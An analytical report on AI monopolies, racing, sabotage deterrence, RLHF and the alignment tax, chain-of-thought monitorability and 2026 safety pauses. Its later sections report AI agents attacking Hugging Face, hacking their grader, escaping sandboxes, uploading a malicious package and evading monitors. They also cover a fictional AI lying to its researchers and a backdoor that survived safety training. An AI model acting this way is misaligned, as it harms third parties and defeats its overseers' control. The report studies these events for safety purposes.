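More bombs would have removed only some of these obstacles. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful, so America's lead in bombs was larger after the monopoly ended than during most of it. American planners still did not believe that an atomic attack would force the Soviet leadership to give in.

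### Why Bostrom expected AI to be different

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage if its lead was long compared with the takeoff. According to Grace's summary, the gap between the first project and the next was a few months to a few years in his historical examples. Such gaps varied widely during the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, but it tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion only nine months after the first American hydrogen device. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, and an American reached space 23 days after Yuri Gagarin.

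If the first project is six months ahead of the second and the takeoff lasts one month, the first finishes its takeoff before the second starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, many projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom added that the first project might win even if their takeoffs overlap, provided progress keeps accelerating.

A simple model shows how a small lead can grow. Suppose an AI's ability takes 12 months to double the first time, six months the second, three the third, and so on. A second project follows the same path six weeks behind. When the leader completes its fourth doubling, it is only twice as capable as the follower. When it completes its tenth, about six weeks later, it is 65 times as capable. The model assumes that each project's progress comes from its own ability, not from discoveries that everyone can use.

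AI might also supply some of what the United States lacked in the 1940s. Unlike a bomb, an AI that is good at research might help its owner find enemy factories, design a better bomber and make more bombs. The owner could also copy the AI as often as the available chips allowed.

Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. One participant in the reading group explained that the American government would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of its own destruction, but an AI without moral rules or an aversion to risk might accept it. This makes an unaligned AI more dangerous, but it doesn't give an aligned one the same advantage, because an AI that does what a cautious government wants would also refuse the gamble.

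Christiano argued in a short reply to Grace's post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. Inventors normally sell or lease their technology because it is worth more when more people use it. Wars limit this spread, but countries still share technology with their allies, which leaves at most a handful of competing factions. Grace argued that until an AI project produces most of its own improvements, it gets them mainly from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed.

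A rival might also steal the AI. Bostrom expected that even a project that closely monitored the leader would need months to change its approach. One reader didn't see why, since a government with the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the government might take a while to realise that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. The atomic case suggests that theft is a bigger problem for an AI monopoly than it was for the atomic one. Soviet spies obtained detailed plans from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals a finished AI needs only enough chips to run it.

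Bostrom's argument therefore depends on a takeoff that is short compared with the leader's head start, or on acceleration that the leader mostly produces itself. It would fail if several developers went through the whole takeoff within a few months of each other and roughly kept pace. AI companies have mostly stayed that close so far, but people still did much of the research, and the argument is about a period when AI does nearly all of it.

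A smaller gap would also leave less room for safety. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warned that if developers publish their code and ideas, the race may become so close that nobody can win it while using a safety method that causes delay or limits performance. Room to accept that delay or lost performance, known as the alignment tax, is the best reason for a careful developer to want a monopoly, even if it has no wish to control anyone.

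### A slower takeoff

Kokotajlo used the Industrial Revolution to estimate that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive, even without a sudden jump. The atomic monopoly helps to show how demanding this threshold is. If AI brings change 10 to 100 times faster, as he assumed, the monopoly's 49 months would correspond to an AI lead of two weeks to five months. A company with a five-month lead might therefore be in no better position than the United States was in the 1940s.

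*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* gives Kokotajlo's explanation for why nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution. Spies had whole economies to steal ideas from and decades to do it. An AI company could keep its ideas within one organisation and would need to keep them secret for only a few years.

He illustrated this with a model in which each project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use, and can either publish its discoveries or keep them secret. The leader can use everything published as well as its own secret discoveries, so it can pull further ahead even if the rest of the world discovers more ideas in total. But after distinguishing leads in ideas from leads in time, he concluded that a leader that produces only a small fraction of overall progress would struggle to stay ahead. Keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would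 be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

A slow takeoff probably won't produce a decisive lead unless one organisation does a large share of the research and can keep it secret. A commenter suggested that spying might not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

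Another commenter distinguished a "broad" advantage across many abilities from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming superiority in a single important ability. The American atomic lead was tall. A safe AI that was excellent in one key domain and ordinary elsewhere would also have a tall advantage, so its rivals, like America's, could use their other strengths to make victory not worth the losses.

It may also matter who has the lead. Christiano thought it plausible that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he was more sceptical about companies. Kokotajlo thought a company might take over the American government without a war, through lobbying and activism that its technology made more effective, perhaps along with some underhand methods.

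### The case for racing, and who believes it

By 2024, some people were recommending an AI monopoly as national policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He thought the survival of the free world would be at stake if authoritarian governments got it first. Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

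This case is strongest if China would try to build superintelligence whatever the United States did, because holding back would then let China win without making anybody safer. But if China would start such a project only in response to an American one, the American project would create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort expert opinion on these matters into three groups. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows what each view would imply about how good a safe AI has to be.

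| Doctrine | What its supporters expect | How good a safe AI has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The first developer of superintelligence keeps control of it and can overpower everyone else | It has to come first and excel at research or war |
| Extinction | Developers build superintelligence before they can align it, and humanity loses control | It has to be alignable at all, and others must not build an unsafe one first |
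| Replacement | AI does much of people's work, but countries and economies continue in a recognisable form | It has to be cheap and useful enough for people to choose it |

The first two groups agree that superintelligence is possible, probably soon, and would be powerful enough to defeat any human opponent. They disagree about whether its developers will be able to control it. The third group doubts that AI will be so powerful, and mostly expects slower progress. Evidence about control could therefore settle the disagreement between the first two groups without affecting their disagreement with the third.

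Amadori and colleagues based their classification on published statements, not a poll, so it doesn't show how common each view is. They also work for ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that are very worried about losing control of AI. The groups overlap, too. Amadori and colleagues cite the same essay by Amodei under both dominance and replacement, and they acknowledge that many people who mainly expect dominance also see a significant chance of catastrophe.

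### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Wang argue that any state that tried to gain an AI monopoly would probably fail, because its rivals would sabotage the project first. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attacks.

A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly tamper with the training data, or make the training go wrong in ways that look like ordinary bugs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre, with malware aimed at the power supply or cooling or with missiles, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would not help much, because it would not stop hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also make construction take three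 to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

A project is less likely to survive with each additional rival. If three rivals each have an independent 40% chance of disabling it before it finishes, it has only a 22% chance of surviving (0.6³).

Making an AI safe would not necessarily protect it from sabotage. The leading state's rivals have reason to fear both that it will lose control of its AI and that it will keep control and be able to dominate them. Aligning the AI removes the first fear but makes the second more realistic. A careful developer who hopes to use a short period of dominance to protect everyone might therefore attract as much sabotage as a careless one, unless its rivals believed it would use its dominance for nothing else.

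For deterrence to work, rivals must notice a dangerous project in time and be willing to attack it. Nuclear history only partly supports the idea that they would. The United States didn't attack the Soviet programme even when it had the only bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it seriously considered crippling the Chinese programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Actual sabotage has mostly hit weaker states. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's enrichment equipment, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

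AI projects may be easier to sabotage, because they depend on large data centres and complicated software, and the attacker can often hide its role. But deciding when to attack is harder. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, whereas a government watching a rival's AI project would have to judge how much progress is too much, perhaps from incomplete information. It could act too late to stop the rival, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary commercial system. It would be strong evidence against the theory if a state openly pursued an AI monopoly and its capable rivals failed to stop it or decided not to try.

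Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the standoff has to be maintained. They want governments to agree in advance which responses count as escalation, build data centres away from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. An AI inspector might be able to check a site and report only whether it complies. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Their strategy would mostly gain time, and somebody would still have to use that time to learn how to build a safe AI.

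### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. The assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to survive.

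If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the technology, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

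A state that avoids war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage is likely to be decisive only if progress is extremely fast, because rivals can respond to gradual progress. Fast progress leaves less time to make the AI safe, and the AI would by assumption be stronger than any army that tried to stop it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, which might end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

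Katzke and Futerman's argument about war depends most directly on the assumptions they share with their opponents. Their argument about loss of control is easier to answer. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a state that already had a reliable way to align its AI would have much less reason to fear it. That state would still have to worry about an attack from abroad and about who gave the AI its orders.

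They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their explanation makes sense only if the racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0, but their printed table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the state that holds back. That would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

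With that correction, suppose a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. But this threshold depends heavily on how much a state values winning.

| Value of racing while the rival holds back | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
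| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races regardless of what the other does. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right only if governments consider winning alone worse than mutual restraint. A government that thinks it can control its AI, avoid a war and keep its own institutions intact would prefer winning alone, as in the last row.

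Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could happen. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will race. It would not race if it thought China's chance of building one was below 10%, so good information about China might be worth more than a faster American project.

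Katzke and Futerman expect agreements to work because a project of this kind would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors can distinguish from ordinary commercial systems. They acknowledge that detection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments will break treaties unless they face a threat of force, because armies want the abilities that a moratorium would ban. The two positions overlap, since Hendrycks and his co-authors also want inspections, and Katzke and Futerman also rely on the fear of conflict to discourage cheating.

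### A large lead that isn't decisive

Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that people arguing for a race tend to combine: a decisive AI is possible, American domination would be good, the United States could build such an AI soon enough, and trying to build it would still be the country's best option after rivals react. Someone could accept the first two claims and reject the others.

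Mateusz is most interested in what happens if the third claim is false. The United States might then spend years racing and end up much stronger than China but unable to impose its will by morally acceptable means. Both sides would have more dangerous weapons, and neither would be safe. He notes that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being far more powerful than its opponents. His most extreme example is the island of North Sentinel, whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. This example gives his argument only limited support because, as he partly concedes, no state has much reason to conquer the island.

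The atomic monopoly is a better example for his purposes, because the United States did care about the outcome and had a total advantage in one key domain. The Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The blockade ended after eleven months without any territorial change. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it didn't let the United States dictate terms.

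People can also wrongly believe they are in a race. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb believed they were competing with Nazi Germany, which had decided against a comparable project. In the late 1950s, fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles produced an American build-up. Mateusz found that in early 2025 China was eager to lead in AI and apply it widely, but had given no clear sign that it wanted to dominate the world with a superintelligence.

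Kokotajlo has since turned from how a project might win such a race to how governments might avoid one. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he wrote with many co-authors. Under the plan, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither races out of fear of what the other might be hiding.

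## Safety methods that the whole field took up

A developer has less reason to want a monopoly if its rivals use the same safety methods. The clearest example of rivals adopting a safety method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers. It became standard among language model developers without any treaty or law, because it made their products better.

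### How the training works

A language model's initial training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict how a text will continue, which isn't the same as doing what somebody asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, for a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced ideas for other stories.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did write about the frog. Christiano, a co-author, had earlier worked on RLHF with simulated robots and Atari games.

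The training had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. If one answer scores two points more, that chance is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%.

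In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the language model to score higher. Nobody had to read these answers, which keeps the method cheap. A penalty kept the model close to the version trained to imitate the contractors, because a model that drifts too far can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

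### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if the researchers first gave GPT-3 some well-chosen examples. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

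InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the last step of training, to preserve what the model had learned earlier. The resulting model overtook GPT-3 on one of the tests and stayed somewhat behind on others, and the contractors liked its answers about as much as the earlier version's. Ouyang and colleagues thought developers might not adopt a method with a high tax, so they considered the reduced tax good news for RLHF.

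The alignment tax also depended on the model's size. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had found that modest alignment measures did not harm large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then applied RLHF to models of several sizes at Anthropic. The small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no examples, and about as well as before when given some. Bai, Jones and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about the tax.

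### Why other developers followed

Bai and colleagues concluded that there was "little reason to deploy" a model without this kind of training. Other developers evidently agreed. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same three steps. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its reasoning model R1 an extra round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

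One objection in the 2013 dispute over persuading AI builders was that they would have to scrap their systems and start again. RLHF avoided this problem because developers could add it to a model they had already built. It also gave them an immediate benefit, so nobody had to convince them that AI might one day be dangerous. Its usefulness seems to have mattered a great deal, since industry has not widely adopted several other methods that researchers have proposed for making language models safer.

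RLHF can train a model to be both helpful and harmless. Helpfulness benefits the user directly, but harmlessness often means refusing what the user wants, so developers mostly have other reasons to train for it, such as their reputation and the law. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when training InstructGPT, which usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. Bai and colleagues trained for both and found that they conflict. A model trained only to predict which answers people found helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which ones they found harmless, and vice versa, though larger models were better at learning from a mixture of both kinds of data. The popularity of RLHF is therefore strong evidence that developers will adopt training that makes AI do what its users ask, but weaker evidence that they will adopt training that makes it refuse.

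### What safety training costs now

Later studies mostly measure how much ability a model loses when it is taught to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that reason at length before answering. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals, SafeChain, included long reasoning, while the other, DirectRefusal, had only a short fixed thought. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

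| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason at length | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason at length | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain halved the harmful answers and left the model with 89% of its accuracy. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but made the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. The accuracy lost for a given gain in safety varied between models. With SafeChain, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one percentage point on the science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer.

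The trade-off seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues with this training method, but they tested a simple procedure on medium-sized models. One of their mathematics tests has only 30 questions, so a drop of ten percentage points means three more wrong answers. Their results also contradict an earlier study in which SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues from the wider evidence that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that one must reduce the other.

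Researchers have found ways to reduce the capability that models lose to safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, such as taking the safety examples from an existing reasoning model or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a slight loss remained after such fixes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general ability from adding synthetic text about alignment to pretraining data. The method needs no new algorithm, which also makes it easier for developers to adopt.

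An average can hide that safety training reduces a model's helpfulness more for some users than for others. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) gave four open models harmless questions that sound sensitive, in English and five other languages. They compared each model with a version that had its refusals removed, and another AI judged which answer was more helpful. Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more for users of other languages than for English speakers, and many of those users also got less protection from it. Refusals explained only part of the lost helpfulness, because some answers contained less useful information even when the model complied. One model seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training wasn't working in them.

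By one measure, safety and usefulness have recently improved together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself and compared Astra with older models, not with a version of Astra without safety training. The results show that a developer can improve both at once, but some of the improvement may come from Astra being more capable.

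### Reasoning that people can read

Developers may soon lose another safety property that they got with almost no extra effort. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read these steps and may notice that the model plans to cheat or do something its user didn't authorise.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by about 40 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, called attention to the chance to monitor language models by reading their reasoning. It explained that ordinary language models need to write things down to solve hard enough problems, because the text serves as their working memory. People can usually understand this text because the models learned from human writing. Developers have also mostly rewarded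 the final answer and not the reasoning, so training has put less pressure on models to produce reasoning that looks good.

Models' written reasoning may not stay readable. Korbak and colleagues warned that much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary language, and that new designs might let models reason without words. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They accepted that a developer might reasonably choose slightly less readable reasoning in return for a much better aligned model.

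Early measurements were encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading models wrote reasoning that was easy to follow and mostly complete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reinforcement learning at the current scale did not seem to reduce monitorability much, though it examined only two training runs.

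OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be nearly as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing power and the small loss of ability a "monitorability tax". For example, if the larger model writes 1,000 words for one cent, and the smaller one costs a fifth as much per word but writes 10,000 words, the smaller model's answer costs two cents. The user also has to wait longer, and OpenAI left this delay out of its comparison.

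Unlike RLHF, this gives users no benefit they can see. They pay more for an answer that is no better, and the protection from a misbehaving AI is shared with everyone else. A developer that leaves out this protection can therefore undercut one that includes it.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card called the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said this happened mainly under such instructions, and that Astra was otherwise better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

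The two findings are hard to separate if the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning. In an invented example, an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90% of it, raising 90 flags and missing 10 cases. A newer model misbehaves 60 times and the monitor catches 75%, raising 45 flags and missing 15. The number of flags has halved and the model behaves better, but more of its misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra.

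The announcement came during a dispute about Astra's design. In part of the model, information passes repeatedly through the same layers without being turned into words each time. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that studies have found such "looped" designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. An ordinary model would then need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance, and Christiano thought society was pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold gap. The estimates are not for Astra, which uses the technique only in part.

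Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 joint paper, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design. The decline in Astra is therefore not clear evidence that OpenAI traded readability for efficiency. Several safety experts were more worried that rivals might copy the technique and take it further. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

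A new design need not make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model with a quite different architecture was about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model from the same family. The study used tests that OpenAI had released so that other developers could report the same measurements. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports results from these tests, so their use is spreading. But a developer can publish a falling score and still release the model, as OpenAI did.

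Developers sometimes pay for safety measures that their customers can't see. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost". It based the monitoring on a system it uses internally, where it had tightened controls after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. An embarrassing failure can evidently make a company value monitoring more. But if a method costs too much for a company to adopt when its rivals don't, it will probably spread only by agreement or law.

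### Whether useful methods will keep stronger AI safe

A method spreads without outside pressure when it benefits the people who use it. We can't infer from its spread whether it would keep a far more capable system under control.

Commercial pressure may keep improving alignment, because customers want AI that follows their instructions, and disobedience does more harm as they hand over more work. Ouyang and colleagues argued that using alignment methods on real products shows researchers what works. They also saw RLHF as a building block for several proposals to align superhuman AI, some of which have other AIs help people judge the answers. InstructGPT gave some hope that good behaviour would carry over to new situations, because it followed instructions in other languages and about computer code although its training contained few examples of either.

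Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they weren't facing problems unique to superhuman systems. RLHF rewards answers that people judge to be good, so it can reward a model for hiding its mistakes. Even on ordinary requests, the contractors who judged answers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If nobody can check the million lines of code a model writes, a model that only appears to have done the job well may earn the same reward as one that has. Customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong. Software companies were slow to invest in security for a similar reason, and Microsoft made it a top priority only in 2002, after several damaging attacks. Those companies could recover from their failures and learn from them, which may not be possible if a very capable AI escapes control.

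Evidence on how alignment effort grows with model size is limited. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety for several kinds of risk. In one set of models, the computing power needed to make them resist attacks grew as the 0.6th power of their size, so a model 100 times as large would need about 16 times as much. This is the sublinear overhead that Christiano hoped for. Correcting false answers took about the same effort at every size, while the trend for excessive agreement with users was too uncertain to classify.

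Canale also planted a hidden behaviour in models of five sizes. Training removed it quickly when Canale knew the trigger, but safety training without that knowledge failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The second case is closer to the one that worries critics of RLHF, since developers would not know what to look for in a model that had acquired the wrong goals by itself. These were small experiments by one independent researcher, who makes no claim about the leading models.

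Canale's mathematics gives another reason for caution, because early measurements can hide the risk that eventually matters most. Suppose two risks each take 1% of a developer's budget, which grows in proportion to the size of its models. The effort needed for the first risk grows as size to the power 0.5, and for the second as size to the power 1.2. When the models are ten times as large, the total falls slightly, from 2% of the budget to 1.9%. When they are 10,000 times as large, it is 6.3%, nearly all of it for the second risk. A developer who measured only the first tenfold increase would conclude that alignment takes a smaller share of the budget as models grow.

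If a popular method fails, its popularity may make matters worse. Suppose ten developers use the same method, which has a 20% chance of failing for very capable AI. There is then a 20% chance that all ten lose control of their systems together, leaving no aligned AI to help. If they used ten different methods with independent 20% chances of failure, the methods would be extremely unlikely to all fail, but the chance of at least one failure would be 89%. Using one method is better if a single failure would be a catastrophe, while using several is better if the remaining aligned AIs could contain the failures, which again depends on how capable they are compared with the unsafe ones.

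## Developers that slowed down, and the leads that paid for it

If customers won't pay for a safety measure, the developer has to give up some of its lead to adopt it, so the size of the lead limits how much safety the developer can add. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, which gives some evidence about how much of a lead these measures use up. Before that, people mostly had to rely on scenarios.

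### A fictional slowdown

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the near future with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts out three to nine months ahead of other companies. Its researchers later find that their newest AI has been lying to them about research into its internal workings, probably because the finished research would expose its real goals. By then a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only a few months behind. OpenBrain can either carry on or go back to a less capable model.

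In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain backtracks and uses its lead to build a series of AIs called Safer. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* calls the first of these "a misaligned but controlled autonomous researcher". People can control it because it thinks in written English they can read. AIs do most of the research and all of the coding, while people read the reports and argue about what to trust. This lets OpenBrain do in months what would take hundreds of top human researchers many years.

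OpenBrain's lead in time is too short, and DeepCent catches up, though its AI is secretly unaligned. OpenBrain stays ahead mainly because the American president has made its domestic rivals give up most of their chips, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The two companies' AIs then make a deal. DeepCent's AI gets resources in distant space, and in return it betrays the Chinese government under cover of a peace treaty. The safer AI never has to destroy its rival, but the deal works only because the rival has no loyalty to the people who built it. An AI aligned with the Chinese government would have had no reason to accept.

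Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that "much of this is guesswork" and that they aren't recommending what happens in the story. They wrote the other ending first, in which OpenBrain carries on, and added this one because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. For a few months to be enough in the story, OpenBrain needs AIs that can do years of safety research in that time and a government willing to take its competitors' chips. The story is not evidence that a few months would be enough in reality.

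### A promise that depended on the lead

Anthropic used to have a rule for OpenBrain's situation. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company had committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

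GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out the company's reasons. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because doing so could trigger a very costly pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the old policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

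The new condition makes sense if a lead is what allows a company to slow down for safety. A company far ahead can pause and still be ahead, while one level with its rivals would give up first place to a developer that may be less careful. But the condition is least likely to be met in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic could still choose to pause without a large lead, and it did so later that year.

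### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with possible internet access in its research clusters until it had checked each type of work.

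On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The delays to its research may have cost more. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If running those models took up half of OpenAI's computing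 power, the monitoring would add 10% overall, about the size of gap that Christiano thought society could handle. Unlike a pause, monitoring requires this extra computing power for as long as it continues.

Anthropic had similar problems. Its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

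OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

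OpenAI used the 11 days to make real repairs, but it is hard to know how much safer the company became. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

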